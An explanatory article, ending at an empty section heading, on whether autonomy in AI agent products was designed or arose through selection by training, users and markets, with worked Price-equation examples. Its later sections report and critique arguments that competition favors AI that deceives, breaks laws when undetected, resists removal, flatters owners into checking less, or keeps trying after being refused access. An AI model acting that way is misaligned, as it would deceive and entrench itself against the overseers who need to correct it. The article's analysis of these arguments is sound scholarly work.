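# How developers, users and markets select for AI systems that pursue goals on their own

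## What it means for AI agency to be selected rather than designed

AI agents are software systems that use a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Between late 2022 and late 2026, the largest AI companies moved their main products from chatbots toward agents that operate websites, write and run code, and keep working after the user has left. One account of this change is that developers wanted agents, specified them and built them. The other is that training methods, user ratings, test scores and sales each favored whichever version got more done, and autonomy built up as a result. Both can be partly true. Telling them apart requires a record of what changed, consistent definitions, and a basic understanding of how companies make these systems.

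### From chatbot to always-on agent

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model geared toward answering questions in back-and-forth dialogue, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI’s latest fix for GPT-3* (2022). It could only write text, but it still had some room to act without asking. OpenAI (2022) reported that when a question was ambiguous, the model usually guessed what the user meant, although a clarifying question would have been better.

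OpenAI introduced web access and code execution for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI explained that language models could by themselves only "emit text", and that another process had to follow any instructions in the text. Plugins supplied that process. The browsing plugin let ChatGPT look things up on the web, but OpenAI limited it to retrieving pages, so it could not submit a form. Another plugin ran the model's Python code in a sealed environment without internet access. Users could also switch on plugins from outside firms such as Expedia and Instacart, which let the model use those firms' services.

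Next, on October 22, 2024, Anthropic offered developers a Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving a cursor, clicking and typing (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Early customers tried it on tasks of dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps, in which the model chose each click itself. It was not yet good at this, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, when it worked from screenshots alone. Anthropic released it early to get feedback from developers. Coding agents already existed, and the announcement mentions one, Replit Agent. Shivam's *AI in 2026* describes how such an agent can examine a body of code, find an error, write a fix and run the tests.

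In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could fill out forms and place orders on websites, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI had kept these operations out of its 2023 browser. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* announced a system that had its own virtual computer, chose among several tools as it worked, and could repeat a finished task on a schedule. It asked permission before a purchase, required the user to watch while it sent email, and refused bank transfers. A person still had to start every task, as team member Isa Fulford said in an interview by the venture investment firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Fulford added that in future the agent should do things without the user having to ask.

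Products of that kind reached the public in the autumn of 2026. Meta released an agent called Muse in the United States on September 8, and Anthropic announced Claude Duet on October 21, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026) reported. OpenAI introduced agents called dots on September 29. All three products run on their own cloud machines and keep working after the user closes the app. Also on September 29, OpenAI moved its coding agent, Codex, to the cloud, where tasks continue while the programmer's computer is asleep, according to Shivam's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026).

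*Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep and wakes when an event arrives, such as a scheduled task, a signal from another program or a message from the user. Such agents are still allowed to do little unprompted. According to OpenAI's help pages, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot can read the sources its user has connected and save private notes before any request, but the tools it uses for this cannot send messages, change content or control a browser. Duet checks connected apps every few hours and alerts its user. It waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, or signs or deletes anything, and it does not trade securities even with approval. Duet differs from ChatGPT agent more in who starts the work than in its rule on payments,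 which hardly changed.

### Agency, autonomy and initiative

*Agency* here means the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps toward a goal over time. The word makes no claim about consciousness. *Autonomy* means how much a system does without a human directing or approving each step. It depends on the model, the product around it, and the permissions the user grants. For instance, Claude's computer use worked only with what Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* calls "the appropriate software setup". OpenAI has likewise told developers that a model with a computer environment serves a much wider range of uses than one they can only prompt.

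*Initiative* means doing more than the literal request, or acting when the system could have asked first. A *tool system* only returns information or suggestions for a human to act on. Booking a trip shows how these terms differ.

| Level of autonomy | What the traveller does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool system | Asks for options, then books on the airline's site | Lists flights and explains how to book |
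| 2. Acts with approval | Describes the trip, checks the choice, approves the payment | Searches, compares, fills in passenger details, stops before paying |
| 3. Acts within limits | Describes the trip and sets a budget, once | Chooses and pays, and rebooks if the airline cancels |
| 4. Acts unprompted | Nothing, until a confirmation arrives | Notices a conference in the calendar and books the flight and hotel |

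The second and third rows could describe the same model, with the same skill at planning, under different permissions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) describes how users of OpenAI's dots write rules for which actions a dot performs alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Two people can therefore own equally capable agents with different autonomy. Initiative is greatest in the last row but can appear in earlier ones. A system that must ask before paying shows initiative if it replaces the requested airport with a cheaper one an hour away without telling the user. As for the last row, a dot working unprompted is limited to reading and taking notes, and Anthropic acknowledges that Duet is still weaker at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

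### How developers make and release a model

The work begins with *pretraining*, in which an algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled role as an assistant. OpenAI started from such a model for the first ChatGPT, one that had finished training in early 2022.

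A model learns its role as an assistant through *training on human preferences*. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores replies. It then adjusted ChatGPT through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a number called the *reward signal*, in this case the score of its replies. OpenAI repeated the cycle several times.

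OpenAI said ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers, which looked more comprehensive. Presumably nobody at the company had asked for a long-winded assistant. If the trainers meant to reward thoroughness and length merely came with it, length was a *correlated trait*, meaning one that changes along with the trait under selection although nothing rewards it directly.

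*Reinforcement learning on tasks* scores a model on its results, such as whether a program it writes passes its tests. The model tries many sequences of actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Sequoia Capital reports that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT agent let the models find effective strategies through reinforcement learning across thousands of virtual machines, rather than programming particular patterns of tool use. People still set the goal that these strategies were meant to reach.

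During training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, versions of the model that it can test, release or discard. If the tests count finished tasks, a checkpoint that finishes more of them has an advantage, whatever its other differences. The number of finished tasks is then a *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

The company next builds the chosen checkpoint into a product by adding standing instructions, tools, memory and rules about when to ask the user. It can change these settings without retraining the model, and it can compare them in an *A/B test*, which gives random groups of users different versions and records what they do. After release, the company updates the product. OpenAI offered the first ChatGPT for free to learn from users' feedback. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would continue to adjust how much oversight ChatGPT agent requires from the user, to make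 it more useful while keeping it safe.

### Three claims about intent

*Selection* is a process in which variants differ, people or procedures keep or copy some of them more than others, and the kept variants shape the next round. *Selected agency* is agency that accumulated in this way, because more autonomous variants did better on some measure and without a decision about the total. *Designed agency* is agency that a developer specified as a goal and reviewed as a whole before building it. Someone who says that AI agents came about through selection may mean any of the following:

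1. Nobody intended any of the steps.
2. Developers intended each step, but nobody decided on the total.
3. Developers intended the total, but competition left them little choice.

Laboratories now announce agents as a goal, so the claim that "nobody intended any of the steps" is false as a description of the products. VentureBeat (2025) took the message of OpenAI's 2025 developer conference to be that the time of merely asking an AI questions was over. A year later, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI presented "agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities", and in the event's program it promised to show developers how to stop delegating single tasks and let Codex take on entire problems and goals. The claim is more accurate for narrower behaviors, mostly inside products that companies did mean to build. These include the wordiness of the first ChatGPT, perhaps its habit of guessing,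 and the tool-use strategies that nobody programmed.

The claim that developers intended each step but not the total has better support. For safety reasons, OpenAI prevented its browser from submitting forms in 2023. In 2025 it sold an agent that fills out forms, and six months later it added recurring tasks. In 2026 it let agents read a user's accounts before the user requested anything. Each step had its own purpose and safeguards. This report uses *drift toward autonomy* to mean a rise in autonomy across releases without any single decision to approve the whole. But Fulford's remark about agents that act unasked came more than a year before dots, so the team already wanted at least one of the later steps. That is not enough to show designed agency in the strict sense, which requires a review of the whole as well as a goal. A keynote is good evidence of a goal but almost none of a review.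 Settling the question would require internal records of what the decision-makers were comparing when they approved each release.

Evidence of both user demand and rivalry between companies is easy to find. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that users had been asking for plugins ever since ChatGPT's launch, and by late 2026 customers were asking Anthropic how to make their own products more proactive. Muse overtook ChatGPT at the top of the free chart in Apple's US App Store on September 18, 2026, dots launched eleven days later, and Duet launched about three weeks after that. But a company is unlikely to build an agent with its own cloud computer and connections to thousands of apps in eleven days, so Muse's success probably affected when dots launched and how it was presented more than whether it was built.

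Anthropic also gives a reason for the return of always-on agents that is unrelated to rivals. Its models got better at checking in with the user at the right time, and long tasks became much cheaper. Its Opus 5.5 model was 40% cheaper than Opus 5 for typical work, but on one benchmark of long coding tasks the cost of each solved task fell by 78%. A monopolist with falling costs might have built the same product. And if companies did intend the total, then the agency in their systems was designed, or at least aimed at, and any selection acted on the companies, because those that declined to build agents would have lost ground to those that built them.

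### What would count as evidence of selection

Evidence for selection must include variants that differ in autonomy, a measure that favors some of them, and a lasting change in the next version. A steady rise in autonomy is not enough by itself, because a company that had planned the whole path would produce the same rise.

The plugins of 2023 come fairly close to a test, and the result doesn't fit the simple story well. OpenAI offered browsing, code execution and third-party plugins side by side. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he used the first two every day but had not kept using any third-party plugin (Willison, 2023). He also cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that plugins had not yet found their market. One user's habits and a secondhand remark are thin evidence, but both suggest that users preferred the read-only browser and the sealed code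 environment to the plugins that could act on outside services. Connections to outside apps later returned, and by 2026 a dot could use more than 4,000 of them. Either the models had become good enough to make such connections worth having, or OpenAI wanted them despite the weak early demand.

Operator is a better example of all three parts of selection. OpenAI offered two variants: Operator, which acted on websites, and deep research, which gathered information and wrote reports. OpenAI saw that deep research was better suited to many of the requests people brought to Operator, so it merged the two into ChatGPT agent and scheduled the separate Operator site to close. User behavior therefore had a lasting effect on the next version, which could do more alone than either of its predecessors. Yet users had shown that they wanted research, with no clear preference for less supervision, and OpenAI's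 staff chose to respond with a more autonomous system.

Anthropic is still testing the Duet agent's judgment about when to message its user and will keep tuning it based on what testers report, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Testers who resent interruptions could push Duet toward deciding more by itself what deserves their attention, while testers who missed something important could push it toward messaging them sooner.

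## The levels of selection, from gradient descent to the market

Selection could act at several points in AI development, from a single adjustment of a network's weights (the internal numbers that training changes) to competition between companies. Biologists similarly ask whether evolution selects genes, organisms or whole groups, and have worked out conditions and equations that apply to all three.

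The biologist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), gave three conditions under which a population evolves: its members vary, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in fitness (heredity). Lewontin did not require genes, since offspring could also acquire their traits through culture. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in a surplus of food and one divides faster, its share of the mixture rises. An AI product can likewise gain share in a growing market while its rivals' sales also rise. Dan Hendrycks uses the same three conditions to argue that competition favors autonomous AI.

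The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the trait needs to be heritable, but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage. He also held that variation need not be random and that it makes no theoretical difference whether humans do the choosing. Engineers create most variants of AI products on purpose, so a definition that required random variation would exclude most of the cases here. But Godfrey-Smith added that selection may explain less when the variation already has a direction. If every version a company tries is more autonomous than the last, its users' choices among those versions explain little of the rise in autonomy.

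### Six levels

| Level | What varies | What carries over to the next round | Who or what selects | Rough length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | One network, with no rival versions | The adjusted weights | The training objective, through a calculated slope | Seconds |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Attempts at the same task | Weights that make high-scoring attempts likelier | The reward signal | Minutes to hours |
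| Checkpoints | Saved versions of a model | Weights, if training continues from them | Staff who compare test results | Days to weeks |
| Product variants | Instructions, tools, permissions, choice of model | Settings, code, records of use | Users' behavior and the product team | Weeks to months |
| Company strategies | Plans for what to build and when it should ask | Routines and staff knowledge | Executives and investors | Months to years |
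| The market | Competing companies and their products | Revenue, customers, features that rivals copy | Customers, within limits set by regulators | Years |

The lengths in the last column are guesses at the order of magnitude. In one round with known dates, OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent about six months after releasing Operator.

Rollouts, which are single attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, fit the conditions for selection well because they differ and some earn more reward than others. Later attempts also resemble the successful ones more than the failed ones. Godfrey-Smith's definition of heredity requires only this kind of resemblance, so it doesn't matter that attempts aren't copied. However, training cannot directly reward an action that the model never tries. If no attempt skips a request for permission, for example, training cannot directly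 reinforce skipping one.

Choosing a checkpoint is a weaker case of selection. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and no individual reproduces. He counts such culling as part of natural selection but not as sufficient for it. A company that tests five checkpoints, releases one and deletes the rest has only culled. If it then trains the next model from the released checkpoint, it adds reproduction and completes a round of selection.

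When an AI product succeeds, the company may copy only part of it, and not necessarily the part that users liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an *interactor* as an entity that deals with its environment as a whole, so that its success affects how much copying takes place. An AI product is an interactor in this sense, because users respond to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The company, however, may carry over only one of these. Suppose users like an agent because its permissions are loose, but the company attributes its success to the model. If the company puts the same model into its next product with stricter permissions, that product will lack the autonomy that users liked.

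*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats a company's routines as the counterpart of genes, because they store its knowledge of how to operate. Unlike most genes, this knowledge also spreads between existing organizations. A feature can therefore become common even if the company that invented it doesn't grow, and competitors can keep using a failed company's methods.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

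The bottom level, gradient descent, is the most disputed. At each step of training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every weight in the network, whether a small increase would improve or worsen the score on some examples. Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Only one network exists throughout, so gradient descent doesn't choose among competing versions.

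Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, sees gradient descent as a form of evolution. Under a handful of assumptions, evolution changes a trait, on average, in the direction that increases fitness, and backpropagation is a vastly more efficient way to compute that change. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead draws an intuitive distinction between the two. Gradient descent estimates a local slope and follows it, while natural selection results from unequal reproduction, without any such estimate.

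In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the biologist Frank (2025) shows how natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically related. In a population of networks with different weights, where the better performers gain share, the average weights move toward better performance by an amount that depends on how much the networks differ. If the population narrows until its members are almost identical, the statistical relation between weights and performance becomes an ordinary slope, and the formula describes updates to a single network. Variation determines how far each trait can move in a real population, but a single network has no variation, so the engineer determines this by choosing an algorithm.

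Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's formula can classify the parts of an algorithm but cannot show whether the algorithm faithfully simulates evolution. Grimmer derives the conditions for a faithful simulation by dividing a large, asexual population into small lineages that each drift at random. To a first approximation, the variance of the drift must equal the variance that mutation adds, minus any increase in the lineage's own variance. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from random samples of the data, meets these conditions only with added noise of this kind. Adam, which also carries part of its earlier movement into each new step, needs a change to that momentum as well.

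A single gradient update adjusts one system in a particular direction, so it is not selection if selection requires variants, some of which survive into the next round. The resemblance still matters for agency because in both processes people can choose a score without choosing the behavior that raises it. A network can become more persistent, for example, without anybody asking for persistence. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because it compares different attempts, even when a gradient update then adjusts the weights based on the result.

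### Blind variation and deliberate change

In the standard account of evolution, mutations arise without regard to what would be useful. In Lamarckian evolution, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, organisms also pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. AI companies work in a largely Lamarckian way. If a team hears complaints that an agent asks too many questions, it can loosen the rule about when to ask in the next version rather than wait for a looser version to appear by accident.

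*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of these processes in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses between two actions, and only the one that suits the current state of the environment produces offspring. After the odds of the two states change, Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population recovers most of the growth it loses through unsuitable behavior. With fixed, inherited behavior, this can take arbitrarily long if the individuals with the best behavior are rare at first. With inherited learning, the recovery time no longer depends on how rare they are. If learning works well enough, adaptation is fastest when individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. In the most favorable case, the gain from testing *n* variants grows roughly as 2 log *n*, so going from 10 variants to 100 only doubles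 it, while on harder problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

More search helps only if the test measures the right thing. When Lo and Zhao give their agents a mistaken target, extra variants bring the population to the wrong behavior sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. An AI company that counted finished tasks and ignored unwanted purchases would make the same mistake, and the correction would come when customers left. Lo and Zhao's model is far too simple to predict how long that would take.

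In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes something similar in humans. People learn much faster than their genes change, and culture passes some of what they learn to the next generation. An AI product passes on what it learns only if the company retains the lesson. If an agent learns that one user dislikes interruptions, but the company neither trains on the record nor changes the product, the lesson stays in that user's account.

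What a model learns can affect selection even if its successors don't inherit it, since a company may keep whichever model adapts to its users fastest. Frank illustrates this with a simplified version of Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation. Each individual inherits a string of 20 zeros and ones, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings succeeds, so random search will hardly ever find it. But if individuals can try random changes during their lives, those that start closer to the target succeed more often and leave more copies. Selection can then move the population gradually toward the target, even though individuals pass on only the string they were born with.

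### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as the percentage of cases in which an AI product acts without asking, and w is a variant's growth relative to the average. The first term is the covariance between growth and the trait, which is positive when variants with more of the trait grow faster. In the second term, Δz is the change in the trait from a variant to its successors. E is the average across variants, and multiplying by w gives more weight to those that grew faster.

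Take four variants, each with a quarter of all use. The numbers are invented.

| Variant | Acts without asking | Growth factor | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.8 | 25% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 1.0 | 25% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 1.0 | 25% | 25% |
| D | 40% | 1.2 | 25% | 30% |

The average starts at 25%. To calculate the covariance, we multiply each variant's distance from that average by its excess growth, then average the four products. The products are −15 × −0.2 = 3 for A, 15 × 0.2 = 3 for D, and zero for B and C, so the covariance is 1.5. With faithful copying, the second term is zero, so the average rises to 26.5% in one round. This rise comes entirely from changes in the variants' shares, since no variant has become more autonomous.

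How much the average rises depends on how much the variants differ in autonomy. If they were half as far apart, and growth responded just as strongly to each percentage point of autonomy, the average would rise by a quarter as much, or about 0.4 points. The average may stay the same even when the variants grow at very different rates. For example, customers who want an agent to ask sometimes, but not constantly, could make A and D shrink to 0.8 times their size while B and C grow to 1.2 times theirs. The covariance would then be zero, and the average would remain 25%. Godfrey-Smith discusses this pattern as *stabilizing selection*, which favors an intermediate value.

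Faithful copying is a poor assumption for AI products, because companies change them all the time. If each company in the original example made its next version three points more autonomous, the average would rise by 4.5 points, with 1.5 coming from customers' choices and 3 from the companies' changes. The second part includes everything that happens between a variant and its successor, which may include deliberate decisions, selection among rollouts during training, and side effects that nobody noticed. It would therefore be a mistake to call the first part selected agency and the second part designed agency.

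### Traits that change together

Selection on one trait can also move another. For small changes over one round, biologists estimate this with the Lande–Arnold rule:

change = G × β

β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. G is a table of numbers that gives the heritable variation in each trait and the extent to which the traits vary together. Frank uses a close relative of the rule, the Lande equation, and observes that it has the same form as the main update step in most learning algorithms.

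Consider two traits of an AI agent, task completion and persistence, meaning how readily it continues after an obstacle. Again with invented numbers, let each trait have a variance of 1 and let the covariance between them be 0.6. The developer selects on task completion alone, with a strength of 0.5, and is indifferent to persistence. The two results are:

- task completion: 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5
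- persistence: 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

Persistence therefore rises by 0.3 standard deviations because it is correlated with the trait being selected. Answer length may have risen the same way in the first ChatGPT. Some of the extra persistence would be welcome, such as when an agent retries a web page that failed to load, but it would be less welcome if the agent kept trying after a website had refused it access.

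The developer could cancel the 0.3 increase in persistence by selecting against persistence with a strength of 0.3. But task completion would then rise by only 0.32 instead of 0.5, because the same covariance means that selecting against persistence also lowers task completion. A developer under pressure to improve its test scores would therefore have a reason not to select against persistence.

The behaviors of a single network depend on shared weights, so an adjustment that strengthens one behavior can change another. Because one network has no population in which traits could vary together, the calculation would need a measure of how much the behaviors overlap in the weights they use, in place of the covariance.

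### When levels oppose each other

Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that affects particles inside the cell. The mutant particles suppress the normal ones and so spread within a cell, but a fungus that contains only mutant particles dies. Selection between particles favors the mutant, selection between organisms favors the normal type, and the mixture stays in balance. In house mice, Lewontin found selection at three levels at once. Certain genes get into more than their share of successful sperm, but two copies kill or sterilize the animal, and the sterilizing kind can wipe out a small population.

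Something similar could happen if a company's reward signal favors agents that ask before acting while customers prefer agents that act without asking. In the example of the four invented variants, the average rate of acting without asking rose by 1.5 points as customers moved toward the more autonomous ones. If training then lowered every product's rate by two points before the next market round, the total change would be 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 points. The average would fall from 25% to 24.5%, even though the most autonomous product gained the most customers. If training lowered the rate by only one point, the average would rise to 25.5%.

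The speed of selection matters as well as its strength, because many rounds of training fit into one round of the market. Ten training rounds that each reduce the rate by 0.2 points add up to the full two-point reduction. Frank's multilevel version of the Price equation accounts for this by adding up the fast changes inside each group between rounds of selection among groups.

Harré extends the equation to companies that employ both people and AI agents, with separate terms for selection between groups, among the people in a group, and among its AI agents. Further terms cover the links between people and agents, as when the employees with the most effective agents gain influence. Harré notes that a company's routines, unlike genes, operate within rules that people design. This makes opposition between levels less stable than it is in the fungus. Managers who see customers leaving can rewrite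 the reward signal, so a reward for asking may last only as long as the company can bear the lost business. Managers can also resist market pressure. ChatGPT agent and Duet both ask before a payment, although some customers would presumably find it easier if they didn't.

### Missing measurements

The Price equation holds for any numbers because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Frank therefore calls it purely descriptive. It uses each variant's observed growth, so a calculation for one year does not predict the next. The Lande–Arnold rule can make a prediction, but only if G and β are already known.

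Estimating the first Price term for real agents would require knowing how often each competing product acts without asking on comparable tasks and how fast its use is growing. Even then, the covariance would not identify a cause. If the most autonomous agent were also the cheapest, it could gain share among customers who cared only about price. Harré chose the equation partly because it makes no causal assumptions, which suits a general theory but means the equation cannot show whether customers are choosing autonomy.

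G should be easier to estimate, at least inside a company. A developer with a large set of model versions could test each one for task completion and for persistence, and then calculate the covariance between the two. It might be 0.6, close to zero, or negative if the most capable versions were better at stopping at the right point. At −0.6, the same selection for finished tasks would reduce persistence by 0.3.

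## The theoretical case that competition favors autonomous AI, and its critics

The claim that competition favors autonomous AI rests largely on theory, since there are no measurements of how autonomy correlates with success. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to giving advice will lose to systems that act. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the further claim that competition will favor selfish systems, which could be false even if Gwern is right.

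### Acting versus advising

Gwern argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected that they could build very capable AI that doesn't act on its results.

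Gwern's economic objection is that customers want results. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for that. Involving a person also slows the process down. Under Amdahl's law, from computing, the steps that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole process can get. If human review takes half the time of a trading decision, better software can at most double the decision's speed.

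Human checking also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. If an AI needs 50 minutes for a task and a person needs 10 minutes to check it, skipping the check saves a sixth of the time, but it saves two-thirds once the AI needs only 5 minutes.

People working with AI may also stop adding anything to the result. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

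But a mistake in chess can only lose a game. Elsewhere, having a person check an action is worthwhile if the chance of catching a mistake, multiplied by the loss prevented, exceeds the cost of the person's time. A $2 check that catches one mistake in every 100 actions is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $200. If the AI improves and the check catches only one mistake in 1,000 actions, a mistake must cost more than $2,000 to justify the check. As AI becomes more reliable, checks should therefore disappear first from actions where mistakes cost little, and may remain for a long time where mistakes cost a lot. This fits ChatGPT agent and Duet, which still stop before a payment. If somebody else bears the loss, the buyer has less reason to pay for checks.

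Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to adopt them to remain. Companies can also respond to that pressure by giving AI systems only partial autonomy. Trading programs, for example, act without approval but within tight limits.

### Choosing data and computation

Gwern's technical argument is that the ability to act also makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. For example, a system might have to find a cutoff between 0 and 1 from examples that each show whether a point is above or below it. With random points, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples to locate the cutoff to within a thousandth. If it can choose the points, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time and finish in about 10 examples. For an acceptable error of ε, the number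 of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence. It first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself and trying positions that had never come up in human games.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof compares ideal systems, whereas a real agent has to learn when not to act. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes enough data to learn this, and that agents are harder to build and can require much more computation to train.

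The larger problem is that Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include choosing training examples, tuning a network's design, and even attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. The first ChatGPT benefited from attention and reinforcement learning, yet it could only return text. So a developer can gain much of the technical advantage during training and still sell a tool system. The finished product needs to act only when the useful information comes from acting, as when a coding agent runs a program to see whether it fails.

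Still, it may not take much to turn a tool into an agent. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, combines two explanations for why AIs have since become more agentic. One is that laboratories make them agentic because users want it, and the other is that AIs become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Developers chose agency as a goal only in the first explanation; in the second, it would be a trait correlated with the effectiveness they were training for.

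### From autonomy to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from three premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution.
2. Competition between companies and between countries weakens human control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the exceptions that allow altruism to evolve are unlikely to apply to AI.

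Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His first premise is easy to accept, but it doesn't establish which traits will spread.

Hendrycks argues that competition weakens human control by pushing companies to give AI more autonomy. He imagines a company that at first checks its AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, it drops the checks to save effort. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as a request for a new marketing campaign based on past successes. To carry these out, the AI may need access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose business to those that don't. People make the decision at each step, and none of the steps requires the AI to have motives of its own. The weak point is the assumption that a lack of corrections means a lack of errors,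 since reviewers may have stopped looking.

Whether competition favors selfish AI depends largely on how selfishness is defined. Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, regardless of the system's intent. An AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Under that definition, almost any increase in autonomy could count as selfish, because it transfers decisions from people to AIs. The claim that competition favors deception, power-seeking and weak moral constraints is more disputable.

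Hendrycks argues that an AI willing to break the law has more options than one that always obeys it, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. Gwern's proof uses the same reasoning about acting instead of lawbreaking. But an extra option helps only if the system can judge when not to use it, and its owner may face fines or lose customers if it misjudges. Hendrycks's successful agents break the law when they expect to escape detection or when the profit exceeds the fine. Whether competition favors them therefore depends on how often courts and customers discover what they did.

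Hendrycks has a simpler argument about self-preservation. A company is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one that is tightly integrated into its daily work. The integrated AI stays in use without deceiving anyone, as old office software often does. Removing an agent that handles more work alone also leaves a bigger gap, so selection for autonomy could make AI systems harder to remove even if nobody wanted that.

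### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He starts with a minimal definition that includes dog breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, which has made many breeds gentle and obedient.

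Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could be very dangerous.

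Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could produce selfish AI against everyone's wishes, and compare AI with aviation. Flying became safer in a competitive market because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards and accidents damaged airlines. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. An agent's mistakes may also fall on people who never chose to use it, whereas plane crashes kill the airline's own customers.

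The domestication argument does little to weaken the case that competition favors autonomous AI. Shepherds have bred highly autonomous domestic dogs that guard a flock overnight with nobody present. A company that keeps whichever AI agent finishes long jobs on its own is selecting for autonomy in the same way. Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety either, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

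Boudry believes that selection has so far made AI submissive, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers for obedient and cooperative systems, even to the point of making them "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Hendrycks also predicted flattery, because people reward answers that match their beliefs, but treated it as a harmful trait that helps an AI spread. An agent can flatter its owner and still have wide autonomy. If it describes every job as a success, the owner may be pleased and check its work less.

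### The exchange over evolvable AI

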